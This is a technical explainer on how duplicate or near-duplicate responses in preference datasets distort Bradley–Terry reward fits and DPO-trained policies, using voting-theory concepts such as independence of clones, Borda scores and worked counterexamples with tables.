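# How near-duplicate responses shift Bradley–Terry reward estimates and DPO policies

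## Preference data, the Bradley–Terry model and what counts as a clone

In preference training, developers tune a language model on human choices between responses. People read a prompt and two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer, and a training procedure uses many such choices to make the model give the favoured kind of answer more often. The two best-known procedures are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a numerical score called a reward and then trains the model to produce responses that score highly, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which combines the two steps. Both need a pool of responses for people to compare, and this pool may contain the same answer several times, in identical or slightly different words. These repeats are called clones, a term from voting theory. Clones can change the scores, the ranking of the answers and the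 final model's behaviour, sometimes in unexpected directions.

### From choices to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which developers start from a model already fine-tuned on good examples, sample two answers to each prompt, and ask human labellers which one they prefer. For a fixed prompt and two responses x and y, the win probability P(x≻y) is the share of annotators' choices that favour x, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. Some projects collect rankings of several responses and break them up into pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that many deployments keep only the majority's verdict, so training treats a 55–45 split as if it were unanimous.

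The Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, connects these choices to a reward r:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma(r(x) - r(y)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, it wins 95%. The predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

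To fit the reward, developers look for the function r that makes the recorded choices most likely. In practice they minimize the logistic loss, which sums over all comparisons, with w the winner and l the loser of each:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma(r(w) - r(l)).$$

The loss on a comparison is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the winner's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. If one response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its reward grows, so no finite reward minimizes it. Theorists therefore often add a penalty on large rewards, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$, which also fixes the arbitrary constant that can be added to every reward without changing the loss on comparisons.

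In most of the mathematics, each response has a score that can vary independently of the others. A real reward model is a neural network that computes scores from text, so changing one response's score also changes the scores of similar texts. This difference is large for near-duplicates, so a theorem that assumes independent scores may not hold for a trained model.

### From a reward to a policy

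A policy, in this literature, is just the language model seen as a probability distribution π over responses. After fitting the reward, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from π_ref. It is zero when the two agree and grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref rarely produces. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. A smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref to gain reward. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight, so a large β in their formulas corresponds to a small β here.) The best policy multiplies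 each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so a clone can affect the outcome through either the reference probabilities or the rewards.

DPO rests on the observation that this correspondence also runs backwards. Every reward has a best policy, so one can start from a policy and read off the reward for which it would be best, which is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$ up to a constant. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression in place of the reward in the logistic loss and train the language model on it directly:

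$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}\right).$$

DPO trains a policy without fitting a separate reward model or sampling from the policy during training. It still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and its results still depend on which pairs people happened to compare.

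### One reward for many annotators

Annotators often disagree about which response is better, and the same person may choose differently when asked again. *TaP* (2025) had three PhD students label the same pairs independently and found agreement close to 80%, above the 60–75% range it uses for comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases, and their milder preferences were unreliable enough that the researchers excluded them when testing models. Both samples are small, but preferences between near-duplicates will usually be mild, so labels on such pairs are likely to be mostly noise.

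Preference data look the same whether one annotator chooses inconsistently or two annotators disagree. A single reward can fit one annotator's inconsistency perfectly if it follows the Bradley–Terry model, but disagreement is harder to fit. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, model disagreement by giving each annotator their own reward function. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the win probability is the average over annotators. An average of several logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve, so there may be no single reward that reproduces the averages over a whole set of responses.

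Their proof that no method can recover the population's mean reward uses two responses, a and b. In one population, everyone's reward for b is 0.69 higher than for a. In the other, half the annotators favour b by 9.2 and half favour a by 0.69. Response a wins one third of the comparisons in both populations, so pairwise data can't distinguish them, even though b's mean reward exceeds a's by 0.69 in the first and about 4.3 in the second (own arithmetic, with the constant κ in their construction set to 10,000).

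Fitting one reward to such a population produces a compromise, whether or not anyone intends it. Halpern and colleagues call this preference aggregation, which is what voting rules do. Recording who gave each label helps only partly. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that binary comparisons flatten differences between people even when the dataset identifies each annotator.

### Where the question came from

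Voting theorists studied this problem long before it came up in training language models. Tideman's *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) opens with his own run for class treasurer at age twelve. He was up against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to split the vote. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Tideman defines clones by voters' rankings. A group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, is a set of clones if no voter ranks a candidate outside the set between two of its members or tied with one of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a given candidate outside the set wins or whether the winner comes from the set, though it may change which clone wins.

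Plurality voting fails because clones split their supporters' votes. The Borda count fails because a clone can help the candidate it copies, which gives that candidate's supporters a reason to welcome it. Under the Borda count, a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. If x′ enters the race and every voter ranks it immediately below x, then x earns an extra point from every ballot and gains on the other candidates.

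Adding a clone can change which of two other candidates wins. In a 48-voter example of Tideman's, v and w are clones, candidate y beats both of them head to head, and candidate x loses to both. Under the Borda count, y wins with the full field but x wins if w is removed, even though no voter's opinion of x or y has changed. Including w makes each candidate's record against v count twice, which helps y and hurts x.

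Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, applied the independence-of-clones criterion to language models. In their example, a group is choosing a restaurant. Whether the group eats Chinese or Indian food should not depend on whether someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, though the choice of floor may. They note that clones are rare among restaurants, but that two chatbot responses may quite commonly be very close to each other. They add that the Borda count, which some standard forms of RLHF implicitly apply when fitting a Bradley–Terry reward, "badly violates independence of clones".

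Conitzer and colleagues did not measure how common such responses are, but Halpern and colleagues give a reason to expect them. A language model's probability tends to concentrate around a few ways of answering, so repeated sampling produces the same substantive answer in many wordings, with the explanation reordered or the length changed. The number of versions of an answer in the pool therefore depends on how developers sampled and filtered responses, and may have little to do with how much people like that answer.

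### Exact, ranked and approximate clones

Tideman's definition needs full rankings, but preference datasets contain pairwise choices. His criterion also concerns only the winner, whereas RLHF uses the reward of every response. Procaccia and colleagues conclude that the voting definition of a clone "does not carry over" and propose their own. The literature now uses "clone" in at least three senses, and a theorem that is true for one sense can be false for another.

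Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, and response x is "Blot the stain, then soak the shirt in cold water."

A response x′ is an exact clone of x if every annotator values the two equally. The simplest example is a word-for-word copy. Annotators who must choose between them pick at random, so P(x≻x′) = 1/2, and both have the same win probability against every other response in the pool.

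A ranked clone is a clone in Tideman's sense, a response that sits next to x in every annotator's ranking. An example is the same answer with a typo, "soak the shirt in cold watter". The two versions do equally well against any third response, because no annotator ranks anything between them, but they need not tie against each other. If every annotator prefers the clean spelling and picks the better answer however small the difference, the clean version wins every comparison between the two. The ranked clone then adds wins to the original's record, where an exact clone would add draws. These wins are the extra Borda point from Tideman's example.

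An approximate clone of a response x is close to x in a chosen metric, and every annotator values the two almost equally. An example is a paraphrase, such as "Dab at the wine and leave the shirt in cold water." For text, Procaccia and colleagues suggest the Euclidean distance between embeddings, the numerical vectors a language model uses to represent passages. They assume that an annotator's rewards for two responses differ by at most a constant K times the distance between them. The win probability between a response and its paraphrase is then close to 1/2. Their win probabilities against a third response are also close, but not necessarily equal, because an annotator may rank that response between the two.

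The text of two answers isn't enough to tell which kind of clone they are, because that also depends on how people choose between them. Suppose the typo lowers an answer's reward by 0.1 for everyone. Under Bradley–Terry choice, the clean version wins 52.5% of comparisons (own arithmetic), and the pair behaves like approximate clones. Under strict choice, with the same texts and values, the clean version wins 100%. Real annotators are presumably somewhere in between, and a pipeline that keeps only majority verdicts pushes its data toward the strict end.

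Exact and approximate clones also call for different remedies. Exact clones are easy to handle in principle because, as Procaccia and colleagues note, their data can be merged before training. They also think generated responses are unlikely to repeat word for word, so approximate clones are the more realistic case. Merging gives no general guarantee for approximate clones, because any cut-off for "close enough" leaves some pairs just outside it.

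The sources use "perfect clones" in two senses. Tideman reserves the term for candidates that every voter would rank as tied, which makes them exact clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) uses it for two candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, which makes them ranked clones. The paper measures how close a pair is to this by the proportion of voters one would have to remove, or the average number of swaps per ballot one would have to make, for the two to be adjacent on every remaining ballot. Neither measure uses text embeddings. Instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule are all independent of perfect clones in this second sense, but with four or more candidates, none of them keeps even a weak form of that independence once the clones are slightly imperfect, so a method that handles perfect copies correctly may fail on almost-perfect ones.

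### What changes when a clone arrives

"Adding a clone" is also ambiguous about how the clone changes two probability distributions. The comparison distribution determines which responses annotators see, and so affects the fitted reward. The reference policy is where preference training starts and what the KL penalty pulls the trained policy back toward. A clone class is a response together with all its clones, and its class mass is the total probability a distribution gives it. A new clone can raise the class mass in the comparison distribution, in the reference policy, in both or in neither.

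If responses A, B and C each make up a third of the comparison distribution, the effect of adding a clone of C depends on how the responses are then sampled. If developers draw uniformly from all four, the combined share of C and its clone rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and A and B each face them more often. If the clone instead splits C's share, with 1/6 for each, the combined share stays at 1/3. The first case corresponds to Tideman's extra name on the ballot, while the second is closer to relabelling.

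The reference policy need not change in either case. A language model ordinarily gives every possible string some probability, so a paraphrase that is new to the comparison data was already a response the reference policy could produce. Earlier training does change the reference policy. A team that fine-tunes its model on fifty rewordings of one stock answer has probably raised that answer's class mass before any annotator compares responses. If the team then reuses an old preference dataset, the comparison distribution has not changed.

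Much of the theory, including the notation of Halpern and colleagues, separates the distribution of compared responses from the reference policy, but in practice the two are often linked. In the basic DPO recipe, developers sample the compared responses from the reference policy, so an answer that is overrepresented in one is overrepresented in the other. Rafailov and colleagues also describe training a stand-in reference policy to imitate the preferred responses in a public dataset when the model that generated the responses is unavailable. A winning answer that appears in ten versions then counts ten times in the comparisons, and again when developers train the reference policy.

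## Proofs about fitted rewards: when a clone changes them and by how much

Adding a clone to the comparison data changes how often the other responses face each opponent. The effect on rewards is easiest to see if we assume unlimited comparisons, which removes sampling noise, and a separate, freely adjustable reward for every response, which removes the limits of a neural network. A single equation then determines all the reward gaps, and most of an exact clone's possible effects follow from it.

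### The win-rate equation

Fix a prompt, write D for the comparison distribution, and suppose developers draw the two responses in each pair independently from D. Up to a constant factor, the average loss per comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{x,y} D(x)\,D(y)\,P(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma(r(x) - r(y)).$$

Now move one reward, r(x), and leave the others alone. Each pair x, y appears twice in the sum, once with x as the winner and once with y. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the two terms together change at the rate D(x)D(y)[σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x≻y)]. Adding these up over all y gives

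$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(x)} = D(x) \sum_y D(y)\,\big[\sigma(r(x) - r(y)) - P(x \succ y)\big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every x. D(x) cancels, and what remains is the win-rate equation:

$$\sum_y D(y)\,\sigma(r(x) - r(y)) \;=\; \sum_y D(y)\,P(x \succ y).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of x, its average win probability in the data. The left-hand side is the same average computed from the fitted rewards. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward therefore means choosing rewards that reproduce every response's average win probability.

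A finite solution exists unless some group of responses wins every comparison against the rest. Any two solutions differ only by a constant added to every reward. If the reward gap between some two responses differed between the solutions, the average of the solutions would have a lower loss than either, because −log σ is strictly convex.

The fit has to match each response's average win rate, but it need not match any individual pair. Suppose 30% of annotators rank three responses a > b > c, 30% rank them b > a > c, 30% rank them a > c > b, and 10% rank them b > c > a, and everyone always picks the response they rank higher. Then a beats b in 60% of comparisons, a beats c in 90%, and b beats c in 70%. With equal weights on the three responses, the fitted rewards put a ahead of b by 0.62 and b ahead of c by 1.10. These rewards imply that a beats b with probability 65%, a beats c with probability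 85%, and b beats c with probability 75% (own arithmetic). Each probability is off by about five points, although the fit matches every response's average win rate exactly.

So once D is fixed, head-to-head results affect the rewards only through the Borda scores. This makes the fit vulnerable to clones, because a Borda score is an average over opponents and a clone changes the mix of opponents.

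### Why rewards follow the Borda score

Let f(t) = Σ D(y)σ(t − r(y)) be the average win probability that the fitted model would give a response with reward t. The win-rate equation then becomes Borda(x) = f(r(x)). Every term in f rises with t, so f is strictly increasing, and one response has a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They credit Bradley and Terry, and separately Ford, with rediscovering it, and Daniels and Jech with restating it. These earlier writers all assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the data, which makes the equation a way of estimating the true rewards rather than a voting rule. Anderson and colleagues proved the ordering result without this assumption, in the form closest to the one above.

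In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought the ordering result to RLHF, proving it for preferences that depend on "hidden context". This means anything that influences a choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. Their theorem includes the penalty on large rewards. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the theorem without the penalty.

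The proof needs a separate reward for each response. Suppose instead that the reward is linear in some features of the text, r(x) = θ·φ(x), with one set of weights θ for all responses. Differentiating with respect to θ gives

$$\sum_x D(x)\,\phi(x)\,\big[f(r(x)) - \mathrm{Borda}(x)\big] = 0,$$

which is one condition per feature rather than one per response (own derivation). The fitted averages can then miss the Borda scores of individual responses, and the order can change. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues in which a linear reward ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers it. The Borda equivalence describes what the loss aims for, and a trained network may only get near it.

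### Two cases in which an exact clone changes nothing

Adding a copy of a response can change the Borda scores without changing any of the gaps between rewards. So copies don't always distort the rewards, even though the Borda count is known to be sensitive to clones.

Suppose first that one Bradley–Terry model generates all the data, so that P(x≻y) = σ(r\*(x) − r\*(y)) for some true reward r\* and every pair. Substituting r\* into the win-rate equation makes the two sides equal term by term, so they are equal for any weights D(y). The solution is unique up to a constant, so the fit recovers the gaps of r\* exactly. An exact clone c′ of c has the same true reward as c, so the same argument holds with c′ in the pool. Adding a hundred clones of c would change every Borda score but none of the fitted reward gaps.

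Exact clones can distort fitted rewards only if the pool contains at least three distinct responses. In the pool {a, b}, any win probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward gap, so a Bradley–Terry model can always match the data, however much the annotators disagree. If a beats b in 75% of comparisons, the fitted gap is log 3, or about 1.10, and adding any number of exact clones of a or b doesn't change it.

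Adding a clone also leaves the fitted rewards unchanged, whatever the annotators' preferences, when the clone takes over part of its original's weight in the comparisons. We can check this by keeping the old rewards and setting r(c′) = r(c). For any response x, the terms for c and c′ add up to the old term for c on both sides of the equation, because x has the same win probability against both copies, and the same fitted probability. The equation for c′ is identical to the equation for c. The old rewards therefore still solve the system, and because the solution is unique, they are the fitted rewards. Procaccia and colleagues prove a version of this with a penalty, as a lemma for their result about similar responses.

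Both arguments also hold for a reward model with shared parameters if it gives the two copies the same score, as it must when their text is identical. When the copies split the weight, the loss is the same function of the parameters as before, apart from a constant from comparing the text with itself. When one Bradley–Terry model generates the data, the argument also requires that the network can represent the true reward (own derivation).

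A clone can therefore shift the gaps in an unpenalized fit only if the data do not fit a single Bradley–Terry model and the clone also changes the class masses in the comparisons. Real preference data will usually meet the first condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where annotators chose the more helpful response in one subset of comparisons and the less harmful response in another. A reward model trained on both subsets is fitted to an average of two different standards.

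Clones can change fitted rewards even when annotators don't disagree. Suppose every annotator has the same values, but their errors follow a normal distribution instead of the one Bradley–Terry assumes, so that a beats b in 84.1% of comparisons, b beats c in 84.1%, and a beats c in 97.7%. With equal weights on the three pairs, the fitted gap between a and b is 1.73. Adding more clones of c moves this gap towards 2.09 (own arithmetic).

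The weight-sharing argument requires c and c′ to face the same opponents in the same proportions. Independent draws from D guarantee this, but real datasets, where a given text may appear in only one or two comparisons, do not. Suppose a beats b in 64% of comparisons, b beats c in 64%, and c beats a in 55%, as in an example population from Procaccia and colleagues. If developers compare a with b, c only with a, and c′ only with b, the fit matches the win rates of all three pairs exactly but gives c a reward 1.35 higher than its exact copy c′ (own arithmetic), solely because the two were compared with different opponents.

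Procaccia and colleagues also restrict their definition of robustness to representative datasets, in which the recorded win rates equal the true ones. In a small dataset, comparisons with a clone provide new information about the original response, so the rewards should change.

### Adding k clones

Suppose the pool has m responses and developers sample uniformly from it. Write S(x) for the summed Borda score, Σ P(x≻y) over the pool, with 1/2 for x against itself. Now add k exact clones of c and sample uniformly from all m + k. Each clone is one more opponent, against which x wins with probability P(x≻c), so

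$$S_{\text{new}}(x) = S(x) + k\,P(x \succ c).$$

With k clones added, c and each of its clones have a score of S(c) + k/2. The lead of x over y changes by k[P(x≻c) − P(y≻c)]. For a given k, this change depends only on how well x and y each do against c, not on how they do against each other or how popular they are in general. If y trails x but does better against c, y overtakes x once k exceeds (S(x) − S(y)) / (P(y≻c) − P(x≻c)), and a single clone is sometimes enough.

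The formula also shows how cloning affects the cloned response c. Each clone gives half a point to c and P(x≻c) points to every other response x, so c gains on every response that it beats more than half the time and falls further behind every response that beats it more than half the time.

When labels record only which response the majority preferred, P(x≻c) becomes 0 or 1 for every contested pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. A response that beats c by 51 to 49 gains a full point from each clone of c, while one that loses by 49 to 51 gains nothing. With the full win rates, the two would differ by only 0.02 per clone.

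Ranked clones behave differently from exact ones. If c always beats its copy, it gets a full point from that comparison instead of half a point, so its reward can only rise or stay level relative to the others. Even in a pool of two, where a beats c in 75% of comparisons, the effect is visible. The fitted gap between a and c is 1.10. Adding an exact clone of c leaves the gap unchanged, while adding a ranked clone that always loses to c cuts it to 0.42 (own arithmetic). Annotators' preferences between a and c haven't changed, but the fit raises c's reward to account for its wins over the clone.

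Uniform sampling isn't essential to any of this. If the class mass of c rises from p to q and the other responses shrink in proportion, the new Borda score of x is

$$(1 - t)\,\mathrm{Borda}(x) + t\,P(x \succ c), \qquad t = \frac{q - p}{1 - p}.$$

Adding k clones to a uniform pool of m responses gives t = k/(m + k). The formula also covers a fall in class mass, for instance when developers filter out so many near-copies that an answer is underrepresented. Then t is negative, and the responses that do well against c lose reward relative to other responses.

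The order of the rewards follows from these scores. To find out how far the gaps move, differentiate the win-rate equation with respect to t, starting at t = 0. Writing ṙ for the rate at which a reward changes and σ′ for the slope of the logistic function, the result is

$$\sum_y D(y)\,\sigma'(r(x) - r(y))\,\big[\dot r(x) - \dot r(y)\big] = P(x \succ c) - \sigma(r(x) - r(c))$$

for every x (own derivation). The right-hand side is the fit's error on the pair x, c. A response that does better against c than its reward predicts gets pushed up relative to the others, and one that does worse gets pushed down. If the fit has no errors against c, the first clone moves nothing, which is why data from a single Bradley–Terry model are safe.

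In the population with four kinds of annotators, a beats c in 90% of comparisons, where the fit predicts 85%. Response b beats c in 70%, where the fit predicts 75%. Clones of c should therefore raise a and lower b. The derivative predicts that one clone widens the gap between them by 0.13, and solving the equation again gives 0.14. More clones widen it further (own arithmetic):

| Clones of c added | Summed score of a | Summed score of b | Fitted gap r(a) − r(b) | Implied win rate of a over b |
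|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.97 | 73% |
| 9 | 10.1 | 7.9 | 1.12 | 75% |
| limit | – | – | 1.35 | 79% |

Annotators prefer a to b in 60% of comparisons throughout. The ranking never changes in this example, but the gap between the fitted rewards more than doubles, and the policy depends on that gap. With β = 0.1, even a single clone, which adds 0.14 to the gap, multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing a rather than b by about four.

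### The limit of many clones

As k grows, the original scores matter less and less, and the average win probability of x tends to P(x≻c). Responses end up ordered by how well they do against c, with the original scores deciding only between responses that do equally well. The rewards have a simple limit too. When nearly all the weight is on c and its clones, the win-rate equation reduces to σ(r(x) − r(c)) = P(x≻c), so

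$$r(x) - r(c) \;\to\; \log \frac{P(x \succ c)}{1 - P(x \succ c)}.$$

In the table, this gives 2.20 for a and 0.85 for b, and their difference is the 1.35 in the last row. The comparisons between a and b remain in the dataset, but their share of it approaches zero, and so does their effect on the fit.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring breadth of acceptability, because a response scores well by being preferred to many different alternatives. That description holds only if the alternatives are different. If the pool consists mostly of one answer, a response can get a top score by often beating that answer, even if people like it less than all the remaining options.

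Cloning a response that only some people reject is riskier than cloning one that everyone rejects. If every other response beats c every time, cloning c doesn't change the order of the others or the gaps between their rewards, at least in an unpenalized fit. Each clone adds a full point to every other response, and the fit sends c's reward towards minus infinity and fits the others as if c weren't there.

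### The penalty on large rewards

The penalty creates a second way for clones to change rewards, unrelated to disagreement.

Procaccia and colleagues minimize the sum of the losses over all pairs in the pool plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$. The condition for a minimum becomes

$$\sum_y P(x \succ y) = \lambda\, r(x) + \sum_y \sigma(r(x) - r(y)).$$

The right-hand side still increases with r(x), so the rewards still follow the Borda order. The gaps are smaller than in the unpenalized fit, by an amount that depends on the size of the pool. For two responses with P(a≻b) = 0.75 and λ = 0.1, the rewards are equal and opposite, so the gap g solves σ(g) + 0.05g = 0.75, which gives 0.88 instead of the unpenalized 1.10. Adding an exact clone of b changes the condition to σ(g) + 0.033g = 0.75 and raises the gap to 0.94. With m responses in total, all of them copies of a or b, the coefficient on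 g is λ/m (own derivation), so cloning a has the same effect as cloning b. The penalty matters less as copies are added because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of penalty terms.

The direction of this effect depends on how the loss and the penalty are scaled. Siththaranjan and colleagues average the loss over pairs but sum the penalty over responses. Under their objective, a clone makes the penalty stronger relative to the loss, so the same gap falls from 0.88 to 0.74. If both the loss and the penalty are averaged, the gap does not change. The table shows the gap between a and b, with λ chosen so that every column starts from the same value (own arithmetic).

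| Copies of b in the pool | Loss and penalty both summed | Loss averaged, penalty summed | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* uses the symbol λ for two different constants within a single page. Its objective sums both parts, but the theorem relating fitted rewards to average win rates (Theorem 2.3 in the preprint, Theorem 2.5 in the conference version) uses averages. Dividing the condition above by m shows that the theorem's λ must be the objective's λ divided by m, but both versions omit this factor. For a fixed pool, this omission only changes what the constant is called. Adding a clone changes m, so the gap stays at 0.88 if the theorem's λ is held fixed but becomes 0.94 if the objective's λ is held fixed.

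Averaging both parts keeps clones from changing the fitted gap when there are two distinct responses, but not when there are three. Suppose one Bradley–Terry model generates all the data, with a ahead of b by 2 and b ahead of c by 2. Without a penalty, clones don't change the fitted gaps. With both parts averaged and λ = 0.05, the fitted gap between a and b is 1.19, and one clone of c reduces it to 1.06 (own arithmetic). The penalty pulls rewards towards zero, and its effect on each gap depends on how flat the logistic curve is there and on the weights, which the clone changes.

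When copies split a response's weight in the comparisons, the penalized fit stays the same if they split the penalty in the same proportions. In the lemma of Procaccia and colleagues, each response's penalty is proportional to its weight, so two copies with half the weight each also get half the penalty each. If each copy gets the full penalty instead, the total penalty on the two copies doubles while their combined share of the comparisons stays the same, and the gaps between their rewards and those of other responses change.

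A penalty that ignores the weights can even break the Borda order. Suppose response a accounts for only 2% of the comparison distribution and b and c for 49% each. Response a beats b in 60% of comparisons and c in 80%, and b beats c in 75%. Response a has the highest Borda score, but with an unweighted penalty and λ = 0.05, its reward is 0.07, well below b's 0.33 (own arithmetic), because so few comparisons pull it away from zero. This example does not contradict the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which assumes that developers sample all pairs equally often. In a real dataset, an answer that appears once among many copies of its rivals is in roughly the same position as a.

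A clone can also cause a harmless shift in the zero point that the penalty fixes. In the summed objective, adding the conditions for all responses shows that the rewards must sum to zero. When both parts of the objective are averaged, the weighted mean of the rewards must be zero. With a clone of b, b counts twice in that mean, so the zero point moves towards b. In the example where the gap stays at 0.88, the rewards of a and b go from 0.44 and −0.44 to 0.58 and −0.29 (own arithmetic).

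Shifting the zero point adds the same constant to every reward. This does not affect the policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The shift would matter only if developers used the raw scores for something else, such as discarding responses below a fixed cut-off.

Procaccia and colleagues define clone robustness by comparing each response's raw reward before and after a clone is added. Under this definition, the shift from 0.44 to 0.58 violates robustness, even though the resulting policy treats a and b exactly as before. Their proof that the standard fit is not robust doesn't rely on such shifts, because the clone in their example changes which response ranks first. But measurements of how far clones move a trained model's rewards should use the gaps between rewards.

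## Worked counterexamples: which rankings flip

Suppose response a has a higher summed Borda score than b, and developers add k exact clones of a response c to a uniformly sampled pool. Then b overtakes a, in both score and fitted reward, when

$$k > \frac{S(a) - S(b)}{P(b \succ c) - P(a \succ c)},$$

provided the denominator is positive. The cloned response can also be a or b itself, with P(a≻a) = 1/2.

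It's easier to see why this happens in a pool with only three distinct responses. If c appears n times in total, a's lead over b is

$$S(a) - S(b) = \big[2P(a \succ b) - 1\big] - n\,\big[P(b \succ c) - P(a \succ c)\big].$$

The direct comparison between a and b counts once, however large the pool gets, while their results against c count n times. A small difference in those results can therefore outweigh even a clear preference for a over b.

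### One clone of c puts b ahead of a

Procaccia and colleagues use a population with three types of annotators to prove that the standard fit is not robust to clones. In this population, 40% rank the responses a > b > c, 30% rank them c > a > b, and 30% rank them b > c > a. Every annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model, with a reward of ln 100 (about 4.61) for their favourite response, ln 10 (about 2.30) for the middle one and ln 1 (0) for the last. Each annotator therefore picks their favourite over the middle response, and the middle response over the last, with probability 10/11, or 90.9%. They pick their favourite over the last with probability 100/101, or 99.0%.

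| Comparison | a > b > c (40%) | c > a > b (30%) | b > c > a (30%) | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 90.9% | 90.9% | 1.0% | 63.9% |
| b over c | 90.9% | 1.0% | 90.9% | 63.9% |
| c over a | 1.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 54.9% |

The majority preferences form a cycle, although each annotator's own values are consistent. With one copy of each response in the pool, a gets 0.50 against itself, 0.64 against b and 0.45 against c, for a summed score of 1.59. The same calculation gives 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c.

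Adding an exact clone of c raises the scores of a, b and c by 0.45, 0.64 and 0.50, to 2.04, 2.14 and 1.91. This means b overtakes a for first place, even though neither was cloned and annotators still prefer a to b in 64% of comparisons.

Solving the flip condition gives a threshold of k ≈ 0.48 (own arithmetic). A fractional k can be read as a sampling weight, so developers could cause the same flip without duplicates by raising c's share of the comparison distribution from 33% to 43%.

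Without a penalty, and with the mean reward over the pool set to zero, adding the clone of c moves the fitted rewards of a, b and c from about (0.120, 0, −0.120) to (0.041, 0.140, −0.090). The implied probability that a beats b falls slightly, from 53% to 48% (own arithmetic). It was already well below the true 64% before the clone was added, because no single reward can represent a cycle. Further clones of c widen b's lead over a, which approaches 0.77. The effect on the policy depends on β.

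Although the preferences in this population form a cycle, there is a reasonable case for ranking a first, because it has the highest mean reward across annotators, at 2.53, against 2.30 for b and 2.07 for c (own arithmetic). The original fit put the three in that order, but adding the clone changed the ranking. The original fit matched the order of the means partly by luck, because Halpern and colleagues point out that under Bradley–Terry choice, win probabilities alone can't reliably identify the response with the highest mean reward, even when there are only two responses.

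Keeping only the majority's verdict on each pair makes the effect much larger. Each response then wins one comparison outright and loses the other, so all three start with a score of 1.5 and equal rewards. Adding one clone of c changes the scores to 1.5 for a, 2.5 for b and 2.0 for c, and b's fitted reward is then 1.06 above a's (own arithmetic). With the full win rates, the same clone puts b only 0.10 ahead.

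### When exact clones help the response they copy

An exact clone of c helps c only against responses that c beats head to head. In the three-type population, c beats a in 55% of comparisons and loses to b in 64%. Four clones of c are enough to lift c above a, but each clone raises b's score more than c's, so cloning c never puts it first. The table gives the scores for other choices of clone. I calculated all of its rows except those for the original pool and for one clone of c.

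| Clones added | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 | a, b, c |
| one of a | 2.09 | 1.86 | 1.96 | a, c, b |
| one of b | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.77 | a, b, c |
| one of c | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 | b, a, c |
| four of a | 3.59 | 2.94 | 3.61 | c, a, b |
| four of c | 3.39 | 4.06 | 3.41 | b, c, a |

Any of the three responses can come first, depending on which one developers duplicate. Duplicating a response helps the one that beats it, so clones of b help a, clones of c help b, and clones of a help c.

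Voting theorists call it teaming when clones help their own class win, vote splitting when clones make their class lose, and crowding when clones change the winner from one candidate outside the class to another. Here, one clone of c causes crowding, and four clones of a cause vote splitting.

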